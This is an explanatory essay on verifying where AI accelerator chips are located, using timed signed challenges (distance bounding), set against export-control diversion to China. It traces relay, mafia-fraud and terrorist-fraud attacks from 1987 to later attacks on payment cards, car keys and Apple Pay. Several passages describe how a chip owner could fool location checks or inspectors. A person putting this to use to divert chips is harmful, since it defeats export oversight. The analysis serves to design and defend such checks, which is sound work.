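# Relay, mafia-fraud and terrorist-fraud attacks on location checks for AI chips

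## How a timed reply can show where a chip is

Location verification for AI chips means determining remotely which country a chip is running in. One way is to time a reply. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a question that only this chip can answer, and the time until the answer comes back limits how far away the chip can be. Cryptographers proposed the general technique, called distance bounding, in 1993, and researchers who work on contactless cards and radio tags have since found many ways to cheat it.

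An AI chip is diverted when it operates outside the country for which it has approval. For example, an exporter might sell an accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, to a company in Malaysia, with approval for use there, and the chip might end up in a data centre in China. Its owner wants to keep it there while the location check continues to place it in Malaysia. US prosecutors allege that diversion has become a large business. In March 2026, they announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of using a front company in Southeast Asia to get $2.5 billion worth of the firm's servers past export controls and into China (Fortune, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

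Governments want a way to check where AI chips are because they lose track of them after shipment. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but its officials can't reliably tell where a given chip ends up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI. The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming law but has not yet been enacted. Eight House members from both parties introduced it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate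 Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. When Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the agreement a day later, congressional leaders had not yet released the text of the defence bill.

The Chip Security Act does not prescribe a timed reply. The May 2025 version would have required chipmakers to include location verification technology before export. The committee's version would instead require exporters to adopt security mechanisms, which could be on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text and points out that any one of these would be enough, that the Commerce Department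 would choose which, and that it would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

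Timing a reply avoids relying on a satellite receiver, which would sit in the owner's building and could report a false position if it were fed fake radio signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes a timed check for AI chips and estimates that faking GPS signals can cost as little as about $200. GPS also works badly indoors, including in data centres. Methods that rely on nearby phone masts or wifi routers would need at least an antenna on the chip, and they too have long been manipulated.

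Sending an inspector is better, but inspectors can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recount an allegation from the Supermicro indictment that smugglers set out non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. A convincingly labelled replica can pass a visual inspection, but it cannot produce a cryptographic signature.

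### The simplest check

A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. Some AI chips already contain a security processor that holds a secret key unique to the chip (the chip-bound key), which the owner is not meant to be able to read. The chip uses this key for attestation, sending a remote party signed evidence of what the device is and what software it is running. A location check can use the same processor and key, and Brass and Aarne thought in 2024 that it would probably need no new hardware on the chip.

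The server that times the chip's reply is called a landmark. In distance bounding, this server is called the verifier, which sends the challenge and decides whether to accept the reply, and the chip is called the prover.

1. The landmark generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The chip's security processor signs the number with the chip-bound key and sends the signature back.
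3. The landmark notes the time at which the signature arrives.
4. The landmark verifies the signature with the chip's public key. If the signature is good, the difference between the two clock readings is the round-trip time, and the landmark converts it into a distance.

The random number is called the challenge, or nonce (a number used once). If the landmark sent the same number every day, the owner could have the chip sign it once, store the signature on a laptop next to the landmark, and let the laptop answer from then on while the chip went to China. If the number is new each time and nobody can guess it, signing cannot start until the challenge reaches whatever holds the key.

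The signature ties the reply to one key, and so to one chip, provided that the key has never left that chip. Without it, any computer near the landmark could send the number straight back, and the reply would show only that some computer was nearby. To check that the chip is where it should be, the regulator also needs a record of which key belongs to which chip and where that chip is allowed to be. For this reason, Brass and Aarne would combine the check with a central registry of chips.

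Both readings come from the landmark's clock, so the measurement does not depend on the chip's clock. If the chip instead sent a one-way message stating when it was sent, the signal would travel only half as far, but the check would rely on a clock inside the owner's building.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

During the round-trip time the challenge travels out, the chip does its work, and the signature travels back. Take away the chip's work and what remains is travel, over a path that covers the distance twice. Hence:

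distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 200,000 km per second in glass fibre and about 300,000 in a vacuum. Suppose a reply takes 5 milliseconds and the chip's processing time is negligible. In fibre, the signal covers 200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 km out and back in that time, so the chip is at most 500 km away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the signal covers 1,500 km, so the limit is 750 km.

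The 500 km figure assumes that the signal travels in fibre, as most long-distance data does. An owner with enough at stake could instead build or rent a chain of microwave towers, which carries signals through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. The 750 km figure holds whatever equipment the owner uses, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but it gives a circle with more than twice the area.

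The landmark can safely subtract processing time from the round trip only up to the shortest time in which the chip could do the work. Suppose it measures a 5-millisecond round trip and subtracts 1 millisecond for signing. It then calculates a limit of 400 km in fibre. If the chip actually signs in 0.2 milliseconds, the signal had 4.8 milliseconds to travel and the chip could be 480 km away, so the limit is 80 km too tight. Subtracting nothing is also safe, but it makes the circle larger than necessary.

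The result is a circle around the landmark, which may cross national borders. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply in 5 milliseconds over fibre, the circle includes Singapore and parts of Sumatra and southern Thailand, so the chip could be outside Malaysia. But it can't be in China, since even Hainan, the large island off China's southern coast, is more than 1,800 km away. A signal needs at least 12 milliseconds to get to Hainan and back at the speed of light in a vacuum, so any quicker reply rules the island out whatever the medium. Brass and Aarne distinguish between locating a chip anywhere in the world, which is hard, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km depending on the method, and the narrower problem of confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country. They thought a solution to the narrower problem was worth adding to chips as soon as possible. If one circle is not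 precise enough, replies to several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must lie where they all overlap.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The formula gives a maximum distance but no minimum, because a reply can arrive late but cannot travel faster than light. The owner can hold a message back for a few milliseconds, a congested router can delay it by accident, and cables take detours. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the key was near the landmark, but a slow one could come from a chip in Shanghai or from a chip across the street on a bad connection.

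A chip can fail the test even when it is in the right country. Kuching, in Malaysian Borneo, is nearly 1,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Kuching would need about 10 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur over perfectly straight fibre, and longer over real fibre. It would fail a 5-millisecond test every time. A landmark nearer to Kuching would fix this, so the method depends on having enough landmarks in the right places. Even then, the delay on an ordinary network varies from one message to the next, which engineers call jitter, and the time limit has to allow for it.

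Only a pass gives information about where a chip is, so the check is useful as a way for an owner to back up a claim. Brass and Aarne describe it in those terms and say that it would not allow invasive, one-sided monitoring. A failure is a reason to ask questions. Avellar and Grunewald would use timed replies as a continuous first line of detection and send inspectors, or ask for a video inspection, when something looks odd. A lasting change in a chip's usual round-trip time is one example, although a data centre that switches to another network provider would cause the same change. Brass and Aarne also mention a harsher response, "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. This would sometimes shut down a chip that was where its owner said it was, because of a broken cable.

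A missing reply is ambiguous for the same reason. A chip in a crate sends no replies, so the check helps little during shipping and warehousing. A regulator cannot tell from the missing reply alone whether the crate is in a warehouse in Johor or on a lorry in Guangdong.

### The owner as adversary

A contactless bank card also answers a fresh challenge with a secret key, but bank card fraud differs in who is cheating. When a thief tricks a payment terminal into accepting a card that is really in somebody's pocket across town, the cardholder is the victim. The cardholder and the bank both want to prevent the fraud, so the thief has to work without their help, using whatever access he can get in a few seconds near the card in a crowd.

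The holder of a diverted chip wants the check to give the wrong answer, and controls nearly everything around the chip. An accelerator normally has no internet connection of its own, so each challenge reaches it through the holder's network and host computer, in a building the holder can lock. The holder decides which messages get through and by what route, and can install other machines wherever it likes, including next door to the landmark.

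An owner who controls the network can make a chip seem closer than it is if the landmark estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. Brass and Aarne give the example of dark fibre, which is fibre-optic cable outside the public internet that a company can have to itself. Traffic on it avoids the usual congestion and routing delays. Suppose ordinary traffic travels at only 100,000 km per second once detours and queues are counted. A landmark using that speed would calculate a distance of 250 km from a 5-millisecond reply, but an owner with a direct private fibre could be sending the reply from 500 km away. The limit calculated from the speed of light in fibre still holds in this case, which is a good argument for using a physical limit instead of an estimate from typical traffic.

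How hard an owner will try to cheat depends on what it stands to lose. Brass and Aarne thought GPS and similar methods were probably good enough for a closely supervised company that is very worried about being caught, but too weak against anyone with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat. They expected timed replies to deter most adversaries, but conceded that technically advanced ones could still manipulate the replies. An owner of smuggled accelerators also has the hardware on its own premises and can work on it unwatched for months. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider strong protection against tampering essential for any mechanism of this kind, and the attackers they consider may include states.

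## 1987 to 1993: mafia fraud, terrorist fraud and the first distance-bounding protocol

The survey *Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2017) traces the relay attack back to a chess puzzle that the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. A little girl who doesn't know how to play chess challenges two grandmasters to games by post, playing black against one and white against the other. When the first master sends his opening move, she plays it against the second, then sends the second's reply to the first. The masters are really playing each other, so she either wins one of the games or draws both. Neither master can catch her by studying the moves, because a grandmaster chose every one.

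In a relay attack, somebody forwards messages unchanged between a distant prover and a verifier so that the prover seems near. The owner of a diverted AI chip could rent a server next to the landmark in Kuala Lumpur and have it forward each challenge to the chip in Shanghai and return the chip's signature. The signature would be genuine, so the verifier could detect the relay only from the delay.

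### The restaurant and the jeweller

Cryptographers found the problem while studying an identification scheme that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had designed for uses such as passports and credit cards. Each card stores a secret number whose square is public. All the arithmetic is modulo a large number whose prime factors only the issuer knows, so nobody else can find the secret by taking the square root. To prove who she is, the holder picks a fresh random number and sends its square. The verifier answers with a random bit. If the bit is 0, she sends the random number, and if it is 1, she sends the random number multiplied by her secret. The verifier squares her reply and checks it against the numbers he already has.

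An impostor can prepare an answer for either bit but not for both, since anyone who had both answers could divide one by the other and obtain the secret. He therefore passes each round with probability 1/2, and the verifier repeats the exchange until an impostor is very unlikely to pass every round. The scheme is also "zero-knowledge", meaning that the verifier learns nothing he could use to pose as the holder later. Shamir told the New York Times that he could go to "a Mafia-owned store a million successive times" without the owners being able to impersonate him.

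In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, took up the example of the Mafia-owned store. When a customer is about to pay for a meal at a Mafia-owned restaurant, the owner alerts a fellow gang member over a hidden radio link. The gang member, who is in a jeweller's shop, then chooses a diamond. The jeweller's equipment sends his fake card a series of questions to verify its identity. The card relays each question by radio to the restaurant, where the owner's equipment passes it to the customer's real card, and the answers return the same way. The jeweller therefore believes he is dealing with the customer, who believes he is only paying for his meal.

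They named this mafia fraud, after Shamir's remark. The gang never learns the secret, so it cannot buy a second diamond once the customer has put his card away. The two checks must also happen at the same moment, and Desmedt and his co-authors concede that the fraud fails if the gang can't arrange this. But Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) point out in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* that the gang won't have to wait long if the customer really does come back a million times. They also compare the fraud to the chess trick, and thank Shimon Even and Louis Guillou for noticing the likeness.

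In the restaurant story, the jeweller is wrong about who is in front of him. Later work on distance bounding uses "mafia fraud" more narrowly, for an attack in which a third party uses an honest, distant prover to convince the verifier that this prover is near. Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues add in *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols* (2010) that, besides relaying messages, the attacker may withhold them or insert his own, for example by questioning the prover before the verifier has asked anything.

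### A prover who is in on it

Desmedt and his co-authors remarked in passing in 1987 that a similar fraud works if the card's owner is willing to help. Desmedt developed the idea in 1988 as terrorist fraud, and Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a border crossing. A man with a valid identity card wants to get a friend into a country. He stays at home while the friend goes to the border with a fake card and a hidden radio. The radio relays each question from the customs officer's equipment to the man at home, who sends back the right answer, and the officer admits the friend under the man's name. The fraud got its name because the consequences could be disastrous if the friend were a terrorist. Unlike the restaurant fraud, it doesn't require waiting for someone to pay a bill.

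The man could also give his friend the secret key, but he might hesitate because the friend could misuse it. Desmedt and colleagues discuss this as renting out a passport, and compare it to Russian roulette. In their example, Alice rents her secret to Brigitte, who travels abroad as Alice. Alice gets the money, and a perfect alibi if she wants to commit a crime at home in the meantime. But Brigitte can also identify herself as Alice near Alice's home, commit a crime there and run away. Alice would then have to explain that she had rented out her identity, and nobody would believe her.

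The usual definition of terrorist fraud therefore leaves this case out. Under that definition, a dishonest, distant prover helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass, but does not hand over the long-term key or anything else that would let the accomplice pass alone next time. Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues observe in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (2012) that if the accomplice had the key, the verifier could not tell the prover and accomplice apart.

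House arrest is a closer parallel to a diverted AI chip than a border crossing is, because the person whose location is being checked is the one cheating. Avoine and colleagues describe a person under house arrest who wears an electronic ankle bracelet. If he leaves home while an accomplice near the monitoring equipment helps the bracelet pass the check, he commits terrorist fraud. He commits distance fraud if he leaves and makes the bracelet seem nearer than it is without anyone's help.

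### Why a stronger signature makes no difference

The attack would still work if the jeweller replaced Fiat and Shamir's scheme with a digital signature on a fresh random number. The gang would relay the number to the restaurant and the signature back to the shop. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this number, and the customer's card did sign it. The jeweller would be wrong about where the card was, but the signature contains no information about location. A longer key or better encryption would not help, because the gang does not need to read or forge the messages.

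Many people suggested that the two sides identify each other, so that the customer would know whom he was dealing with. Bengio and colleagues reject this because the gang can relay the jeweller's proof of identity too. A customer whose card had a screen might still notice a jeweller's name when he was paying for lunch, but at the border the man at home already knows that he is talking to a customs officer. Likewise, a landmark gains little from proving its identity to a diverted chip, because the owner wants the chip to talk to that landmark.

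Desmedt's first remedy was to have the prover sign its GPS coordinates. This would stop the restaurant attack, because the customer's honest card would report the restaurant's position to the jeweller. A dishonest prover, however, could defeat it by faking the GPS signals.

Bengio and colleagues proposed that the shop's equipment cut the radio link by locking the card in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, until the check was over. The mafia's restaurant could install a fake cage, but the gang member's card would still be inside the jeweller's real one and unable to receive the answers. They note that a determined pair of fraudsters might switch to ultrasound. Isolation stops both frauds, and cash machines use it to check cards, according to Bussard and Bagga (2004) in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks*. Isolation does not work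 for an AI chip that has to answer a landmark in another city, because the cable that carries the challenge into the building can also carry it onwards.

In 1990 Beth and Desmedt proposed timing the answers. Suppose both of Conway's grandmasters, now playing in neighbouring rooms, agree to spend exactly three minutes on each move. A master facing an honest opponent sees a reply after three minutes. If he faces the girl, who takes twenty seconds to run each way between the rooms, he sees it after three minutes and forty seconds. She can't make up the time, because the other master won't move any sooner.

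For this to work with cards, their response time must be as predictable as the masters' three minutes, but the time a card takes to compute a signature varies. Avoine and colleagues consider a card that needs 100 milliseconds to answer, with a variation of 0.1%, or 0.1 milliseconds. Light covers 30 km in that time. (They print 30,000 km, presumably meaning metres.) Because the signal travels both ways, the verifier could mistake a card 15 km away for one on the counter.

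### Brands and Chaum's protocol

Stefan Brands and David Chaum found a way round this in 1993. They wanted a computer at the entrance to a building to confirm that the person identifying himself was no more than a few metres away. Their solution was to take the slow cryptography out of the part that the verifier times. What remains is a fast phase of single-bit challenges and replies, with untimed slow phases before and after it. The version with signatures works as follows:

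1. The prover picks n random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the verifier can't read the bits yet, and the prover can't change them any more. One way to make it is to send a cryptographic hash of the bits mixed with some random padding.
2. The verifier picks a random bit c₁, sends it and starts a timer. The prover replies at once with r₁ = m₁ ⊕ c₁, and the verifier stops the timer. The sign ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Prover and verifier repeat this until they have used all n bits.
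3. The prover opens the commitment by revealing the bits and the padding.
4. The prover signs the full list of challenges and replies with its long-term key, and sends the signature along with the opening.

The verifier accepts if the replies are consistent with the committed bits, the signature is valid for the challenges it sent and the replies it received, and no round trip took longer than a set limit, the acceptance threshold.

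Computing an exclusive-or takes at most a few logic operations. Bussard and Bagga estimate that the round trip takes a few nanoseconds if the channel is also fast enough, and light travels only 30 cm in a nanosecond. Ordinary connections are much slower, so the fast phase needs a dedicated channel.

### What an attacker has to guess

In mafia fraud, the attacker stands beside the verifier and the honest prover is far away. The attacker can relay the commitment, the opening and the signature, because the verifier doesn't time them. In the fast phase he doesn't have time to consult the prover between receiving a challenge and answering it, so he has to ask the prover either before the challenge arrives or after he has answered it.

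If the attacker runs the fast phase with the prover before the verifier starts it, he has to make up the challenges. He can calculate the prover's bit from each reply, since mᵢ = cᵢ ⊕ rᵢ, and then answer all the verifier's challenges correctly. But the prover signs the made-up challenges it received, so the signature matches the verifier's challenges only if the attacker guessed every one correctly.

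If the attacker queries the prover only after answering the verifier, he has to guess the prover's bits. He can then forward the verifier's real challenges to the prover and get a signature that covers them, but the signature matches the replies he sent only if he guessed every one correctly.

Either way he has to guess one bit per round, with a 1/2 chance of being right. The rounds are independent, so his chance of passing all n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. At one attempt a second, he would need 12 days on average to get past 20 rounds and 136 years to get past 32, and every attempt requires the victim's card. The signature makes asking early risky. Without one, as in Hancke and Kuhn's 2005 protocol for radio tags, the attacker's chance rises to 3/4 per round.

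A dishonest prover acting alone knows its own bits but is too far away to receive a challenge and reply in time. Suppose the protocol only required it to send back m₁, m₂ and so on, whatever the challenge was. A prover 3 km away that knew when each challenge was due could then send each bit 10 microseconds early. Each bit would arrive just after the challenge went out, so the prover would seem to be in the room and distance fraud would succeed every time.

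Exclusive-or prevents this because the correct reply is different for a challenge of 0 and a challenge of 1. A prover that replies before the challenge arrives has to guess it, so its chance of success is again (1/2)ⁿ. The commitment is also necessary, because without it the prover could send arbitrary bits early, wait for the challenges, and then claim to have picked whichever values of m made its replies correct.

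### The accomplice answers and the prover signs

Brands and Chaum left terrorist fraud as an open problem, and their protocol does not stop it. A four-round run shows why. The dishonest prover is far away and picks the bits 1, 0, 1, 1. Before the fast phase, it sends them to an accomplice next to the verifier, together with the commitment and the padding that opens it. The accomplice passes the commitment to the verifier, and the fast phase begins.

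| Round | Bit the accomplice received in advance | Verifier's challenge | Accomplice's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The accomplice has nothing to guess and replies as quickly as an honest prover would. When the fast phase is over, the accomplice tells the prover the four challenges, which can be done by telephone. The prover signs the list of challenges and replies, 01 11 10 01, and sends the signature back. The accomplice then opens the commitment and gives the verifier the signature. All the verifier's checks pass, so it accepts the prover, which may be on another continent.

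Avoine and colleagues give this attack's probability of success as 1, and extra rounds don't lower it, because they only make the list of bits longer. The prover also risks little, because the accomplice gets only four random bits and a signature, all valid for a single run. The verifier will send new challenges next time, so the accomplice will need the prover's help again.

The timer limits the distance to whoever answers the fast phase, which takes only the random bits. The long-term key is used later, in an untimed step, and can be anywhere. Cremers and colleagues note that until the final signature arrives, the verifier has no cryptographic evidence of who sent the replies. The signature then shows that the holder of the key vouches for the replies, but not that the key was nearby. The verifier can infer that the key was nearby only if the prover kept its random bits secret. An honest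 prover does, which is why the protocol stops mafia fraud. Bussard and Bagga, among others, later tried to discourage dishonest provers by tying the bits to the key, so that sharing enough of them to pass would reveal the key.

The attack also assumes that the prover can get the bits out of its own device before the fast phase. Avoine and colleagues call this the white-box model. In their black-box model, the cheating owner can neither observe nor tamper with what the device computes, so his chance of success falls back to (1/2)ⁿ, the same as for an attacker committing mafia fraud. The black-box model applies to the owner of an AI chip as long as he cannot extract the secrets held in the chip's security processor.

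The simple check for AI chips does not have this gap between timing and signature, because the landmark times the signature itself. Whoever answers must either hold the key or reach it quickly enough. Timing the signature introduces the imprecision that Brands and Chaum set out to avoid. An error of 15 km would make a door lock useless, but it hardly matters when a landmark in Kuala Lumpur is used to check whether a chip is in China.

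## From 2005: relays against payment cards and car keys, and the timing checks that followed

Until 2005, mafia fraud was mostly theoretical. That year Gerhard Hancke, a researcher at Cambridge, relayed signals between a contactless card, the kind used to open office doors, and a reader over a radio link with a range of 50 metres. One device posed as the card at the reader while another communicated with the real one. Avoine and colleagues credit him with the first practical attack of this type. The reader had a time limit, but it was long enough for the relayed answers to arrive.

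### Chip and PIN

Many designers still thought relays would be too difficult and costly for criminals. In *Keep your enemies close* (2007), Drimer and Murdoch set out to show otherwise by acting out the restaurant story with Chip and PIN, the British system in which a customer puts a card into a terminal and types a PIN.

In their version, Alice is paying $20 for lunch while the waiter's accomplice, Carol, buys a $2,000 ring. The waiter's terminal looks normal, but he has replaced its electronics and connected it to a laptop behind the counter. A hidden wire connects Carol's fake card to a laptop in her backpack. The two laptops relay messages between the terminal and the fake card, and when Alice types her PIN, a synthesised voice reads it to Carol over a headset.

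Drimer and Murdoch tried this relay attack in a shop with a live terminal, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, and the payment went through. The equipment cost less than $500, according to *Distance-bounding protocols* by Kuhn, Hancke and colleagues. Alice sees a $20 charge on the waiter's terminal and notices nothing wrong until her statement lists a ring instead of her lunch. Her bank sees a valid cryptographic code from her card and confirmation that somebody entered the right PIN. Under British practice at the time, she was liable for the loss.

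The terminals hardly limited the attackers' time. The relay still worked when Drimer and Murdoch added three seconds of delay, long enough for a radio signal to reach a card 450,000 km away, farther than the Moon, and come back.

Drimer and Murdoch found several ways to get round a tighter time limit. Most of a terminal's requests are predictable, so an attacker can collect the card's answers in advance. Only the step with a fresh random number gives any evidence of distance, and the card may take about 100 milliseconds for encryption in that step. The card also takes its clock signal from the terminal. If the waiter's terminal runs the clock 1% fast, the card finishes a millisecond early, and the relay can use that millisecond to transmit messages. Drimer and Murdoch still saw some value in a tighter limit, because criminals who had built slow equipment would have to redesign it.

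### Car keys

With passive keyless entry, a driver can open and start a car while the key stays in a pocket. The car sends a low-frequency signal that carries only a metre or two. A key that receives it sends back a cryptographic answer by ordinary radio, which carries up to 100 metres. The design assumes that any key able to receive the signal is close to the car.

In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011), Francillon, Danev and Capkun relayed the car's signal to a distant key by holding one antenna near the car and another near the key, connected by cable or radio. The key's reply could reach the car unaided, so they only had to relay the car's signal. They tested ten systems from eight manufacturers, and all were vulnerable. Cable relays worked at up to 60 metres, the longest distance they tried, and with an amplifier they could reach a key in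 someone's pocket from up to 8 metres away. The equipment cost between $100 and $1,000. One owner asked them to test his car because a similar one had recently been stolen from him.

Any log the car kept would show that the owner's key had opened it. None of the cars stopped the engine when the thief drove out of range of the key.

The cars' time limits varied widely. The strictest allowed 35 microseconds of added delay, and the most lenient allowed somewhere between 10 and 20 milliseconds. An earlier relay for contactless cards, which decoded the signal into bits and re-encoded it at the other end, had added 15 to 20 microseconds. Francillon and colleagues forwarded the radio wave itself and added only about 0.12 microseconds over 30 metres. Even the steadiest key they measured varied by 11 microseconds between its fastest and slowest replies, about ninety times as much, so a limit tight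 enough to catch the relay would also have locked owners out of their cars.

For the time being, they advised owners to keep the key in a metal case or take out its battery, though either makes the key less convenient. In the longer run, they wanted manufacturers to adopt distance bounding. Fourteen years later, *SoK* (2025), a review of keyless entry, still lists relays among the old attacks for which the industry needs a viable solution.

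### Hancke and Kuhn's two registers

A verifier can catch a relay that fast only if the prover answers almost without computing. Boureanu and Vaudenay's *Challenges in Distance-Bounding* gives the example of a supermarket payment terminal that must accept a card touching it and reject one in the pocket of a customer queuing a metre away. The card then has at most 6.6 nanoseconds to receive a challenge, work out the reply and send it.

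Brands and Chaum's exclusive-or is simple enough for this, but their protocol also needs a commitment beforehand and a signature afterwards. In *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, Hancke and Kuhn (2005) dropped both so that a cheap tag without a battery could run the protocol. Their prover and verifier share a secret key.

1. The verifier sends the prover a nonce.
2. Each of them feeds the nonce and the key into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They take 2n bits of output and split them into two lists of n bits, the registers R⁰ and R¹. This may take several milliseconds, but nobody is timing it.
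3. The verifier sends a random bit and starts its timer. If the bit is 0, the prover replies with the next bit of R⁰, and if it is 1, with the next bit of R¹. The prover discards the other bit of the pair. They repeat this until they have used up the registers.
4. The verifier compares the replies with its own copy of the registers. It accepts if they are correct and none of them was late.

Here are the first four rounds of an example that Hancke and Kuhn give:

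| Round | R⁰ | R¹ | Challenge | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prover doesn't have to sign anything at the end, because the correct replies depend on the key. But without a signature, it is less risky for a mafia-fraud attacker to query the prover early with made-up challenges. In each round he gets one bit of the pair, and the prover discards the other.

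Half the time, the verifier then sends the same challenge that he made up, and he has the correct reply. The other half of the time, he has the bit from the wrong register, which tells him nothing about the one he needs. He has to guess, and he guesses right half the time. His chance in one round is therefore

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

and his chance of passing all n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ. Against Brands and Chaum's protocol it is only (1/2)ⁿ, because one wrong guess spoils the final signature. After 20 rounds, his chance is about 1 in 315 with Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, which needs 49 rounds to match the roughly 1 in a million that Brands and Chaum's achieves in 20.

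The attacker would do even better if he could question the prover twice with the same nonce, sending the opposite challenges the second time, because he would then have both registers. One way to prevent this is for the prover to contribute its own nonce, so that the registers differ in every run.

Hancke and Kuhn thought the extra rounds were worthwhile because very short radio pulses are prone to errors. Over a noisy channel, Brands and Chaum's prover would have to send all the challenges and replies again, slowly and reliably, before the verifier could check the signature. Hancke and Kuhn's verifier can instead accept a few wrong replies, but this also helps an attacker. With 64 rounds, the attacker's chance of success rises from about 1 in 100 million if no errors are allowed to about 1 in 10,000 if the verifier accepts up to four wrong replies.

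Drimer and Murdoch adapted the protocol to the metal contacts of a bank card, where errors were negligible, and built what they believed was the first complete implementation of distance bounding. They used 64 rounds and simulated distance with cables of up to 2 metres. They estimated that even an attacker with perfect equipment would need the real card within about 6 metres of the terminal. The additions to the card were small, but banks would have had to replace both cards and terminals.

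Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, like Brands and Chaum's, does not stop terrorist fraud, because a dishonest prover that can read its own registers could send the contents of both to an accomplice. Hancke and Kuhn explicitly assume no such collusion.

### Timing a whole message

Contactless cards send data so slowly over their ordinary radio link that Hancke and Kuhn put its distance resolution at around a kilometre. Clulow, Hancke and colleagues warned in *So Near and Yet So Far* (2006) that channels not designed for minimal delay put distance bounds at risk. One reason is that an ordinary receiver waits until well into each bit before deciding whether it is a 0 or a 1, so an attacker with better equipment can decide sooner and use the time saved to hide the relay's delay.

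Card makers nevertheless kept the ordinary link and timed whole messages over it. Some MIFARE cards, a common type of contactless card, now offer a "proximity check", in which the reader and card exchange eight-byte random numbers that the card then authenticates. Kuhn and colleagues tested a card with a stated maximum reply time of 1.7 milliseconds, and it replied in 1.6. They put the timing slack, the gap between the acceptance threshold and the fastest honest reply, at 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds for these cards.

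Mastercard's relay-resistance protocol, part of the contactless payment specifications since 2016, works in a similar way. The reader sends a 32-bit random number and measures the time until the card replies with a random number of its own. The card's reply also includes estimates of how long the exchange should take, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. If the reply is late, the reader tries up to twice more. If the replies are still late, the reader may decline the payment or refer it to the bank, depending on its settings.

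Authentication comes later, when the card signs the payment. Its signature also covers the reader's random number and the timing estimates. Without the signature, an attacker could pass off a fast card as a slow one and use the extra time to relay messages. He could still query the card early, but he would have to guess the reader's number, with a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

In *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments* (2020), Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues were the first to implement Mastercard's protocol, and they found it practical against relays as slow as those researchers had shown until then. They also point out that a dishonest reader trivially defeats any such check, since it can report any time. This matters for payments because shops own their readers, whereas in a location check for AI chips the regulator can choose who runs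 the landmark.

### What Radu and colleagues broke

Contactless cards are easier to relay than Chip and PIN cards, because a small payment needs no PIN and the victim doesn't have to take out the card. Apple Pay normally asks for a fingerprint, a face or a passcode, which should make a phone safer, but in 2019 Apple introduced a mode that lets commuters pay at ticket barriers without unlocking their phones.

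Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, used this mode to take money from locked iPhones. London's ticket barriers send out a distinctive sequence of bytes, and a locked iPhone would start a payment when it received a recording of that sequence. Radu and colleagues relayed the payment to an ordinary shop reader and altered some of the messages so that the reader treated it as approved by the owner. The attack worked with a Visa card on the phone for every amount they tried, up to £1,000. They used their own cards, and no fraud check stopped the payments.

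The attack had to alter messages as well as relay them, and Visa could have checked the altered messages but did not. Mastercard authenticated the type of merchant, so the researchers could relay a locked iPhone's Mastercard payment only to another transport reader. Locked Samsung phones approved only payments of zero, and the transport operator charged for the journey later. Apple and Visa each thought the other should fix the problem. The researchers reported on their website, *Our Attacks on ApplePay-Visa & Visa-Level1*, that the attack still worked in January 2023, more than two years after they had told Apple about it.

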